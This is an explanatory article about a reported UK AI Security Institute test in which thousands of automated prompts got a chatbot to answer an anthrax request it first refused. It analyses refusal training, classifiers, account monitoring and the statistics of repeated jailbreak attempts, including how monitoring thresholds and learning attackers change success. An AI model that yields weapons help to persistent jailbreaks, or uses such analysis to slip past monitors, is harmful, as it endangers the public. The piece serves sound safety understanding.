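# The UK AI Security Institute's automated breaking of a chatbot's refusal to answer on anthrax (May 2026)

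## What was reported about the demonstration

In May 2026, The New York Times reported that four experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, got a chatbot to produce instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused their first requests but eventually answered after they used software to send it thousands of prompts. The newspaper withheld the chatbot's name, and neither the prompts nor the answer is public.

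A chatbot is a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and compose replies a fragment at a time. A prompt is the text a user types. The developer, the company that builds and runs the system, adds safeguards, which are measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help. Users mostly see refusals, replies in which the system declines to help, but refusals are only one of several layers of safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to give the blocked help anyway.

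A red team attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The practice is older than chatbots and is common in computer security. In automated red-teaming, software sends the prompts and checks the replies, so a small team can try far more wordings than its members could type.

### The test in the order reported

The fullest reprint of the article, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), opens with four unnamed artificial intelligence experts at work on the chatbot on "a recent Tuesday" in an Edwardian government building on Parliament Square in London. A few lines later, the reporters quote Xander Davies, the 25-year-old computer scientist who leads the institute's red team ("We try really hard to get the answers out"), but they do not say whether he was one of the four.

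The experts first asked the chatbot, in various ways, for a list of what a person would need. It declined, saying “I’m sorry I can’t help with that”. The reporters quote only this refusal, so it is unclear how many phrasings the experts tried or whether the chatbot gave the same reply to each.

The experts then used what the reporters call a custom algorithm to send the chatbot thousands of automated questions and prompts. "Custom" presumably means that the team wrote or adapted the algorithm for this purpose.

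The chatbot eventually answered with what the newspaper described as a detailed list of materials and equipment and step-by-step instructions for doing the work at home. The reporters rightly give no further specifics.

The whole episode takes up three short paragraphs at the top of a long profile of the institute, so readers will naturally fill in what the reporters left out. They write that the AI "caved", which suggests a person worn down by nagging. The software may have kept up one long conversation until the replies changed, or it may have opened thousands of fresh conversations, nearly all of which failed, and found one wording that happened to work. The article is consistent with both. It also reads as if everything happened in one sitting in front of the reporters, but they do not say so. Nor do they say whether the four were doing their ordinary work that Tuesday or putting on a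 demonstration for visitors.

The newspaper's wording is also a poor guide to what the chatbot wrote. The reporters write of "ingredients" and a "lethal mixture", words that would fit a poison or an explosive, but anthrax is a disease caused by a living bacterium, *Bacillus anthracis*. Governments treat it as a weapons risk because the bacterium forms tough, long-lived spores that can kill people who breathe them in, and because someone has already used it as a weapon, in letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The chatbot's answer may have been biologically sensible, and the reporters may have reworded it for a general audience. Or the answer itself may have treated anthrax as something to blend, in which case it would have been much less alarming than it sounded.

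### One article and its copies

The New York Times published the article, by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur, on 24 May 2026. Currier (2026) recorded the date and both bylines a week later in a blog post, *Inside the British Lab Hunting for Dangers Lurking in A.I*.

Other outlets then ran the same text. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, added conversions into ringgit and kept the Times' copyright line. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) appeared on a Nigerian site but gives the institute's budget in Singapore dollars, which suggests it was copied from another reprint. It also lacks a few paragraphs that The Star kept, including an interview with the institute's interim director. The Italian site Startmag published an abridged English version, *Here is how the British government tests chatbots to uncover AI threats*, which changed the refusal to "Sorry,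 I can't help you". It also made a more serious change. The Times had reported that the institute co-opted AI systems into sharing instructions for chemical and biological weapons, but Startmag said the institute used AI systems to share such instructions, which sounds like a different activity.

None of these outlets added any reporting on the test, so the four versions of the story amount to one account, and the copies do not corroborate it.

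This is more a reason to be careful with the details than to doubt the basic account. The head of the red team spoke on the record. The reporters also write that the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, so success against one more chatbot is roughly what one would expect. But the reporters got that track record from the institute itself, which has some reason to show visitors a test that works, since its job is to make governments take these risks seriously. It is easy to believe that the team broke through a refusal on anthrax, but the particulars ("thousands", "detailed", "at home") have no second source.

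The date of the demonstration is uncertain, but Tuesday 12 May 2026 is a reasonable guess. The Times' photographer took a picture of Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, at its London offices that day. However, 5 May and 19 May were also Tuesdays before publication, and newspaper photographers often visit on a different day from the reporters. The caption does not connect the photograph with the anthrax test.

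### The institute

The institute grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in May 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to TIME’s *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised them by moving the discussion from economic opportunity to risk, and got each of them to agree that British officials could test their newest models before release. The officials belonged to a month-old task force that the government had modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit.

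On 2 November 2023, as a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park ended, Sunak's government made the task force permanent and called it the AI Safety Institute. In its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government gave it a very wide remit, from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. The government also promised that developers would not be "marking their own homework" on safety, a phrase Sunak was still using in a 2026 interview with the Times.

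The institute's name and emphasis changed in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications. His first example was the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, followed by cyber-attacks and then crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Asking a chatbot about anthrax is therefore close to the institute's main purpose.

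The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no regulatory power, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model.

The Times reports that the AI Security Institute has roughly 100 staff, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, so the newspaper's figure may cover only technical staff. Staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. The people who broke the chatbot's refusal on anthrax were professionals using a tool they had built, so the test doesn't show how a less skilled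 person would have fared.

The Times reports £360 million of government backing for the institute but doesn't say over what period. The institute's website gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, a rate at which £360 million would last about five and a half years. The institute was two and a half years old when the article appeared, so the £360 million probably includes money it had yet to spend. By either figure, it is large for its kind. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British government has since promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

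TIME reports that in 2023 British officials asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the most valuable property the companies have. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request when they saw that they could do the testing they wanted through a chat interface. As far as the article shows, the four experts in the anthrax test also worked with prompts and replies, as a member of the public would.

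What the researchers knew about the system beforehand is less clear. Satariano and Mozur write that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create the top models. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has "privileged access to their development approaches". These statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different companies or levels of detail. The answer matters somewhat here because a red team that knows how a developer built its safeguards has an advantage over an outsider who is guessing.

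### What is not public

Eight facts would help a reader to judge the episode, and none of them is in the article.

- The name of the chatbot. The Times agreed to withhold it “for safety reasons”, so the reporters evidently knew it. They mention ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini elsewhere in the article, in connection with other findings, and those mentions are no clue to the system in the anthrax test.

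- Whether it was the ordinary product or a test version. The institute examines models both before and after release, and a version supplied for testing need not have all the safeguards that surround the public one. The conditions may differ in another way. Under the compromise that TIME describes from 2023, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute’s tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. A customer who sent thousands of prompts about anthrax from one account might attract attention. Nobody has said whether anyone at the developer was in a position to notice these.

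- The number of prompts. “Thousands” could mean two thousand or nine thousand, and there is no count of how many failed before one succeeded, or of how many succeeded.

- How long it took. The only word on this is “eventually”. The article does contain a figure of about six hours, but it belongs to a separate test, in which the red team got hacking tips from OpenAI’s newest ChatGPT.

- What the algorithm was. Beyond its being custom and automated, the reporters describe nothing: not how much a human steered it, and not whether it also read the replies and picked out the successful one, or left that to the experts.

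- Whether a specialist checked the answer. The reporters call the four people artificial intelligence experts. They also describe the institute as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, so people with relevant knowledge may have been down the corridor. But there is no mention of any of them reading what the chatbot wrote. Chatbots produce fluent and detailed text whether or not it is correct, and “detailed” is the strongest word the Times uses about the quality of this answer.

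- Whether the institute or the developer already knew of the weakness. If the team had broken this chatbot before and was repeating the attack for visitors, the scene would be a replay of an old finding. If not, the reporters happened to be there for a new one. The article is compatible with both.

- Whether the developer fixed it. Davies describes the usual course of things: the red team shares its results with the company, and “They try to fix it, report something back to us”. That is a statement about how the institute works in general, and the reporters do not say what happened in this case. The answer may never come out. The Times notes that the institute keeps much of its research private, and more than a year earlier TIME had found that it often disclosed neither its test results nor whether companies had acted on them, for what it called security and intellectual-property reasons.

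## How a chatbot is made to refuse

Developers of well-defended chatbots train the language model that writes the replies to decline harmful requests. They also run classifiers, separate models that read requests or replies and flag the ones that look harmful, and they track which accounts accumulate flags. Any of these safeguards can stop a request, and the user often can't tell which one did.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed figures on their safeguards in research papers and in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

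### The trained model

The four experts started with a request for a list of what a person would need to make anthrax. A model that receives this request from a member of the public has been through two rounds of training. After the first, on general text, it would have continued almost anything a user typed. In the second, the developer gave it harmful requests together with acceptable replies, or had it write replies and scored them. Software then adjusted the numbers inside the model to make replies like the acceptable or high-scoring ones more likely.

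The developer decides what counts as a good reply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs, sets refusal as the target for any request for help with a biological weapon. For dual-use topics, which serve both medicine and weapons, the target is an answer too general to act on. When OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, it called its newest version of this training "safe-completions". A chatbot that works as intended may therefore answer a question about anthrax in general terms instead of apologising and refusing.

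The developer's policy shapes the training, but the finished model contains no list of banned subjects. It computes the probability of each possible next fragment of a reply from the conversation so far, and the software picks one, repeating this until the reply is complete. After refusal training, the reply to an obviously harmful request is very likely to begin with an apology. That probability depends on the exact wording of the request, so rewording it can change the reply. Most chatbots also pick fragments with some randomness, so even an identical request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

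Such a model answers some requests it should decline and declines some it should answer. How often it errs depends heavily on the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, published on 4 May 2026, gives the share of biology prompts on which the model was safe without help from any classifier. It was 98.9% for prompts from real use, 94.4% for an easier set of artificial prompts and 48.1% for a harder set.

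The gap is wider in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, replied safely to 94.3% of test prompts in the most severe biology category, but refused only 10.3% of prompts written by attacking software. That score is low partly because the software targeted OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to resist such attacks, refused 98.2% of the same prompts, half of which came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training. Training can greatly strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, but OpenAI still expects some jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind.

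### The classifiers

A classifier takes in text and, instead of replying, outputs a score or label for other software to act on. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that anyone can download. This classifier labels a message safe or unsafe and gives the policy category that scored highest. The operator decides whether to allow the message, block it, redirect it or send it for review. To teach the classifier to tell harmful text from harmless text, its developers paired harmful examples with harmless ones that were nearly harmful.

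Anthropic introduced its own version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier checks the request and another checks the reply. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language that Anthropic used to generate artificial training examples. Under those rules, the chatbot should help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

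A classifier that screens requests has to work before there is an answer to check. The same question about bacterial spores can come from a student, a vet or somebody planning an attack, so the classifier will sometimes block an innocent question that sounds alarming or allow a dangerous one that sounds dull. In ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, OpenAI gave this step a simpler task. A fast classifier checks only whether the text is about biology and, if it is, sends it for closer review. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 96.0% of the biology text, and 73.7% of what it sent on was about biology. Reviewing the rest used some computing time but didn't cause any answers to be withheld. The missed 4% is the more serious error because that text skips the closer review, though the same check runs again on the reply.

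A classifier that reads the reply has better evidence, since the danger lies mostly in what the chatbot tells the user. In ChatGPT agent, a slower model reasons about the text and sorts it into one of OpenAI's categories: weapons work with hardly any legitimate use, high-risk dual-use help, or general explanation. The system then shows or withholds the reply. OpenAI tested this monitor on deliberately hard material, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 83.8% of what it should have stopped, but about a third of what it stopped was safe. OpenAI chose to catch as much as possible, accepting that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

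Anthropic later merged its two classifiers into one. A reply can look harmless alone but harmful next to the question, so the newer classifier reads both together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this cut human red-teamers' successes by more than half but required 50% more computation. To reduce that computation, Anthropic added a small probe that screens exchanges first. The probe reads numbers that the model already computes as it writes, and only suspicious exchanges go on to the larger classifier. A false alarm from the probe only leads to a second check, so Anthropic can set a low threshold for flagging exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on this system, reports a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with running the merged classifier alone.

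OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Astra in higher-risk uses. If a probe raises an alarm while the model is writing, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check clears or blocks it.

The classifiers stop many of the unsafe answers that training does not prevent. On the biology prompts that OpenAI built to be difficult, it found that GPT-5.5 Instant alone was safe 48.1% of the time, while the model and its monitors together were safe 92.3% of the time. The combined system still failed on about one prompt in thirteen.

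### The account

A classifier or monitor can flag a suspicious exchange, and the flag can remain after the conversation ends. Account monitoring uses flags from many conversations to judge the user. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a threshold to a closer automated review and sometimes to a person. It worries less about one answer getting past one safeguard, because it thinks an attacker would need to come back repeatedly for help with successive problems. In 2025 it estimated that this would take weeks or months.

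Account monitoring works only after suspicious activity has accumulated, and by then the user may have some answers. It can also mistake legitimate work for a planned attack, since a microbiologist who works on dangerous bacteria may be flagged repeatedly. Monitoring also requires the developer to know who is asking. Many businesses build their own apps on OpenAI's models, and all of an app's users may reach the model through one customer account. OpenAI lets those businesses attach an identifier to each user's traffic, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

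In account enforcement, the developer acts on the judgement by warning, limiting or banning the user. OpenAI can add monitoring to an account, restrict its access to biology or move it to a stricter setting in which GPT-6 Astra declines a wider range of dual-use questions. It can also suspend or ban the user, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", and a wrongful ban takes away all of a legitimate customer's access at once. An attacker who isn't banned can keep trying, which matters more when the attempts are automated.

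OpenAI tested this process in 2025 by running two days of its red team's traffic through it. Every red-teamer active on those days was sent to human review, and staff banned their accounts. This result is only mildly reassuring, because people who spend their days trying to extract biological weapons information are among the easiest users to detect.

### The source of the reported refusal

The reply that the Times quoted, "I'm sorry I can't help with that", could have come from several of these safeguards. The trained model is probably the most likely source, since refusal training tends to produce stock apologies like this. But a developer can also have its product show a fixed message, which could be a similar apology, when a classifier stops a request or withholds a reply. A refusal caused by a stricter setting on a flagged account would look the same to the user.

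An outsider can easily misjudge whether a chatbot's refusals come from the model itself or from the safeguards around it. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of one OpenAI model on requests about evading biosecurity screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Versions with the full public safeguards refused every time, but an early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused. A customer would have seen only refusals and had no reason to suspect that the underlying model would usually have complied. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

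If the experts had a test version, some safeguards may have been off. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such an arrangement, in which the company disabled account bans and selected other safeguards so that the institute could test parts of the system separately. Since the set-up of the anthrax test is unknown, the Times report isn't enough to determine where the refusal came from. The eventual answer got past whatever safeguards were running. If these included a classifier that checked replies, it let through what the reporters describe as step-by-step instructions, but the experts' task was much easier if there was no classifier.

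### Missed threats and blocked science

Each of these safeguards has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. A more cautious safeguard lets fewer harmful requests through but denies more students, doctors and vaccine researchers the answers they need. Hardly anyone asking about bacteria is planning an attack, so even an accurate classifier can stop far more innocent questions than harmful ones. If ten of a million biology questions came from people who mean harm, a classifier that caught 95% of those ten and wrongly stopped 1% of the rest would stop nine or ten harmful questions and about 10,000 innocent ones.

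Anthropic's prototype classifiers held up through thousands of hours of human attacks, but they refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. The improved version of February 2025 let through 4.4% of jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 86% for an unguarded model. It made the chatbot refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic began using these classifiers with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models. By January 2026, the merged classifier and its lightweight probe had cut wrongful refusals to 0.05% and the added computing to about 1%.

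Monitoring can also slow a chatbot's replies. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI's reasoning monitor is slow enough that smaller classifiers select what it examines, and that it sometimes runs alongside the chat so users don't have to wait.

Anthropic's averages make the system look better than it would to a biologist, because most of the queries behind them have nothing to do with biology. Two tests from 2026 covered only biology. SecureBio sent OpenAI's models a mix of requests they should refuse and requests they should answer. *BioFirewall* (2026) counts how often each of three Claude models declined to screen biological sequences for hazards.

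| Test | Model | Refused when harmful | Refused when harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, reported by OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% |
| SecureBio, reported by OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |
| *BioFirewall*, August 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| *BioFirewall*, August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| *BioFirewall*, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

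The two tests used different material, so their percentages aren't comparable. In SecureBio's test, the newer OpenAI model refused more of the harmful requests than the older one, but also nearly five times as many of the harmless ones. A better trade-off is possible. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxin sequences as Claude Sonnet 5, but only about a sixth as many harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no harmless requests, but no harmful ones either. Since the task was itself a safety check, some of these refusals would have hindered people trying to prevent misuse.

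Developers can also soften the trade-off by treating users differently. OpenAI's trusted access programme for biology gives vetted organisations riskier dual-use help than the public gets, but still blocks weapons work. This suits a large institute with staff to handle the application, but a student or a very small laboratory may well be limited to the public settings.

### Why biology has the heaviest protection

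OpenAI decides how strongly to protect a model partly by rating its abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In biology and chemistry, a "High" rating means that the model could meaningfully help a novice trying to create a known threat capable of severe harm. OpenAI must then apply its strongest biological safeguards. ChatGPT agent received this rating in July 2025, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 received it in August. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of OpenAI's Instant models to receive it, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Both GPT-6.2 models, released on 17 November, also have it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

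The rating is a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave GPT-6 Astra four written tests of laboratory knowledge, and the model scored above OpenAI's warning level on three. For example, it scored 55.8% on 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, where the warning level was 31%, based on how well strong human experts did.

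Refusal training makes these tests harder to interpret, because a refusal is scored the same as a wrong answer. On one test, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% under that rule and 90.0% with every refusal counted as correct. The warning level was 80%, so whether the model scored above it depended on how refusals were counted. OpenAI counts them as correct, to be safe. It also says that studies of people working in real laboratories could still change its conclusion.

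A higher rating, "Critical", applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole process without human help. GPT-6 Astra reached it in cybersecurity but not in biology. OpenAI now uses the same design of misuse monitor for cybersecurity as for biology, so its biology safeguards are less distinctive than they were.

OpenAI puts biology ahead of chemistry because a biological attack could do very great harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) adds the practical reason that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because blocking it takes little away from ordinary users. This applies to work on weapons themselves, but much less to the ordinary laboratory skills around it, where most wrongful refusals are likely to occur.

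The institute found that protection varied widely outside biology. It was inconsistent even within a single subject, where some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In a public competition to attack AI systems, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well the systems resisted. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

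### Models anyone can download

Nearly all of a chatbot's safeguards run on the developer's own computers. When the developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, people can download it and run it on machines where the developer has no classifiers, sees no accounts and can't ban anyone. The refusal training comes with the weights, but AISI reports that basic techniques can remove it cheaply. If someone finds a weakness later, the developer can't fix the copies people already have.

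A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can protect that service with its own classifier, such as HaloGuard, but this doesn't protect copies of the model that others run. A more promising defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The institute has seen early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while it keeps the useful ones. It is still unclear how precisely the method can separate the two in practice, which matters a great deal in biology, where they overlap so much.

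## Why thousands of automated attempts can succeed where a few fail

The four experts' own requests failed, but the thousands their software sent eventually produced an answer. Chance alone could explain the difference, because a chatbot's replies are partly random and a program can make many more attempts than a person can.

### The process in outline

In automated red-teaming, one program sends prompts to the system under test and another checks the replies. People decide beforehand what counts as a harmful answer and later review the replies the checker flags. The checker saves them from reading thousands of replies, nearly all of which may be refusals.

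Checkers make mistakes, and more attempts produce more mistakes as well as more successes. If a checker wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless replies as a success, it would report about five false successes in 5,000 attempts, even if the chatbot had refused every time. Someone who knows the subject has to read those five replies before the team can claim a success.

OpenAI was already combining software and people for red teaming in 2024, when its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* described manual, automated and mixed methods. Outside experts took part in both the manual and automated testing.

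### The arithmetic

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that the chance it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all of N attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that p is 0.001, so one attempt in 1,000 works on average.

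| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a thousand attempts don't guarantee one, because some runs of that length contain two or three successes and others contain none. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at about 693 attempts.

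A tester therefore learns very little from a few refusals. A chatbot that answered one in 20 harmful requests would be very unsafe, but someone who asked it ten times would still get ten refusals about 60% of the time. The experts' first requests could have failed whether the chatbot's safeguards were strong or fairly weak.

Real models do have these small chances of failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had software generate 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then estimated how likely each question was to draw out harmful information. For many questions, the chance was above zero but below 1%. Even with jailbreaks that seemed not to work, a model that usually refused sometimes gave useful instructions when the researchers repeated the same input.

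A developer that tests a model on a few hundred questions can easily miss failures this rare, which then appear when the public sends billions. Jones and colleagues found that they could use the highest-risk questions in a small test to forecast the worst ones in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure for 86% of misuse cases. This is imprecise, but a developer that only records the absence of failures in 900 questions has no estimate of the risk in the larger set.

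### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true of a chatbot. Similar prompts tend to fail for the same reason, and a classifier that blocks one version of a reply will probably block the next. After 500 failures, a tester has reason to suspect that the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the first seemed to be.

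Some of the best figures for checking the formula come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser.) Prompt injection differs from getting a chatbot to answer a weapons question, but the statistics of repeated attempts are similar.

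Anthropic reported one such test in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). Attacking software had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer. Without extra safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in about nine of the scenarios, but all of the roughly 15 successes were in a single scenario. In a similar test with 40 coding scenarios, the formula predicts at least one success in about 27, but the software succeeded in 13.

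The formula also overestimates the success rates on two sets of attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model on an earlier set, with up to 100 attempts. Anthropic gives results for newer models on a 2026 set, with up to 15 attempts, so the two sources' success rates aren't comparable. The predictions in the table come from putting the success rate for one attempt into the formula.

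| Model | Source | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap is small at ten attempts and very large at 100. The main reason is probably that the measured rates are averages over scenarios that differ widely in difficulty. If one harmful request has a 0.002 chance of succeeding per attempt and another has no chance, their average is 0.001, for which the formula gives 99.3% after 5,000 attempts. But the first request would almost certainly succeed by then and the second never would, so the average success rate could not exceed 50%.

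In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the mathematics of this effect. They used data from repeated attempts to jailbreak versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 with 159 harmful requests. For each individual request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. For example, if the chance of success per attempt is p = 0.001, every 693 further attempts halve the chance that all of them have failed.

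The average over all the requests improved much more slowly for most of the models. A few requests had such a small chance of being broken on each attempt that they remained unbroken after many attempts, and once the easy requests were broken, these made up nearly all of the rest. When there are enough of them, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly as N^(−b), a pattern called a power law. The exponent b depends on how the chances are distributed close to zero. If they were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, b would be 1, and halving the unbroken share would take twice as many attempts.

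Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, was the exception. The attackers got it to answer every request within their budget, so there were no requests it kept refusing to hold down the average, and their success rate rose faster than any power law.

These averages are a poor guide to the May test, in which the experts pursued one request against one chatbot. If every attempt had the same chance of success, and that chance was above zero, the formula for a single request applies. Nobody outside the test knows what the chance was.

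The chance that an attempt succeeds may also be zero. If a model never learned the information, no number of attempts will produce a correct answer. A classifier might block every reply that a particular kind of attack can produce. A tester who sees only failures can't tell whether the chance is zero or just very small.

Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an AI assistant, trying to make it reveal secrets, and all of them failed. By a standard statistical rule, if the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures are still consistent at the 95% confidence level with each similar attempt having up to about a one in 2,000 chance of success. Willison concludes that the failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail.

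According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Claude Fable 5's developer, Anthropic, ran a larger test through a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal jailbreak, which would work across many harmful requests. If each jailbreak counted as one success, the rate would be one in 50,000, and 5,000 attempts would have only about a 10% chance of at least one success. Sending thousands of prompts to a well-defended system can therefore be a waste of time.

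By contrast, the formula gives too low a probability for software that learns from the replies, because its chance of success rises as it makes more attempts. Suppose a program has a chance of one in 10,000 on each of its first 1,000 attempts and, having learned something, one in 100 on each of the next 1,000. It is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the formula with the starting chance gives only 18% for 2,000 attempts.

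Automated attacks can succeed much more often than human ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. In prompt-injection scenarios that differed from those it was trained on, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human red-teamers did so in 13%.

The word "thousands" in the Times report doesn't imply a success rate of one in several thousand. The reporters' description fits an algorithm that learned from replies, and if the institute's did, it may have used most of the prompts to learn, and later ones may have worked often. The description also fits an algorithm that didn't learn and may have got the answer by rare luck.

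### When the developer is counting

All of this assumes that the attacker can keep trying. A customer of a public chatbot may not be able to, because each attempt can trigger a flag and the developer can close an account with too many flags.

Suppose that half the attempts are flagged and the developer closes the account at the tenth flag. The user will make about 20 attempts on average. If p is still 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 2%, compared with 99.3% for somebody who can make 5,000 attempts, even though the chatbot is equally likely to answer any given prompt in both cases.

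The result depends heavily on what share of attempts the classifiers flag. If they flagged only one attempt in 100, the tenth flag would come after about 1,000 attempts, and the user would succeed more often than not. A classifier can therefore be useful even when it doesn't block the exchange it flags, because each flag brings the account closer to closure.

A developer can't just set the limit on flags very low, because a biologist whose harmless questions were flagged 1% of the time would reach a limit of ten after about 1,000 questions.

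A large number of attempts can attract attention even without a classifier that understands biology. During the challenge that Willison describes, Google automatically suspended an account because too many emails were arriving, not because anyone had worked out what the emails were for.

### The conditions of the institute's tests

Government testers may not face these limits. In September 2025, OpenAI described how the institute had tested the safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 against biological misuse, starting that May. Account bans were disabled, so the testers could continue however many times they were flagged.

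OpenAI also gave the testers a lot of information that an outsider wouldn't have, including prototypes of safeguards, the company's internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitored the chats. The testers could use versions of the models with some restrictions removed, and OpenAI built custom set-ups for them in response to what they found. The two teams met about once a week. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute's evaluations of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

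With this help, the institute's team found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, some by hand and some with automated attacks. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards during the work. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and they set off many flags while developing an attack that did so. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably have caught a malicious user doing the same work and eventually led to a ban.

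This conclusion is plausible but partly a prediction. Because the bans were off, the test could show how many flags the attackers raised, but not how quickly OpenAI would have acted on them or what the attackers would have obtained first. OpenAI also had an interest in this reassuring conclusion, although it reports that the institute also thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

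Anthropic similarly describes the conditions of its prompt-injection tests as deliberately permissive, since the attacking software practises on the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they face, and each further attempt adds to their risk of detection. Developers have good reason to test this way, because a well-informed tester may take a few days to find a weakness that would take an outsider months, so the developer can learn of it first.

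The Times doesn't report the conditions of the anthrax test, and the meaning of the result depends heavily on them. If account bans were turned off, the experts showed that some input could get past the safeguards that were still running, but not that a member of the public could have sent thousands of prompts about anthrax without being banned.

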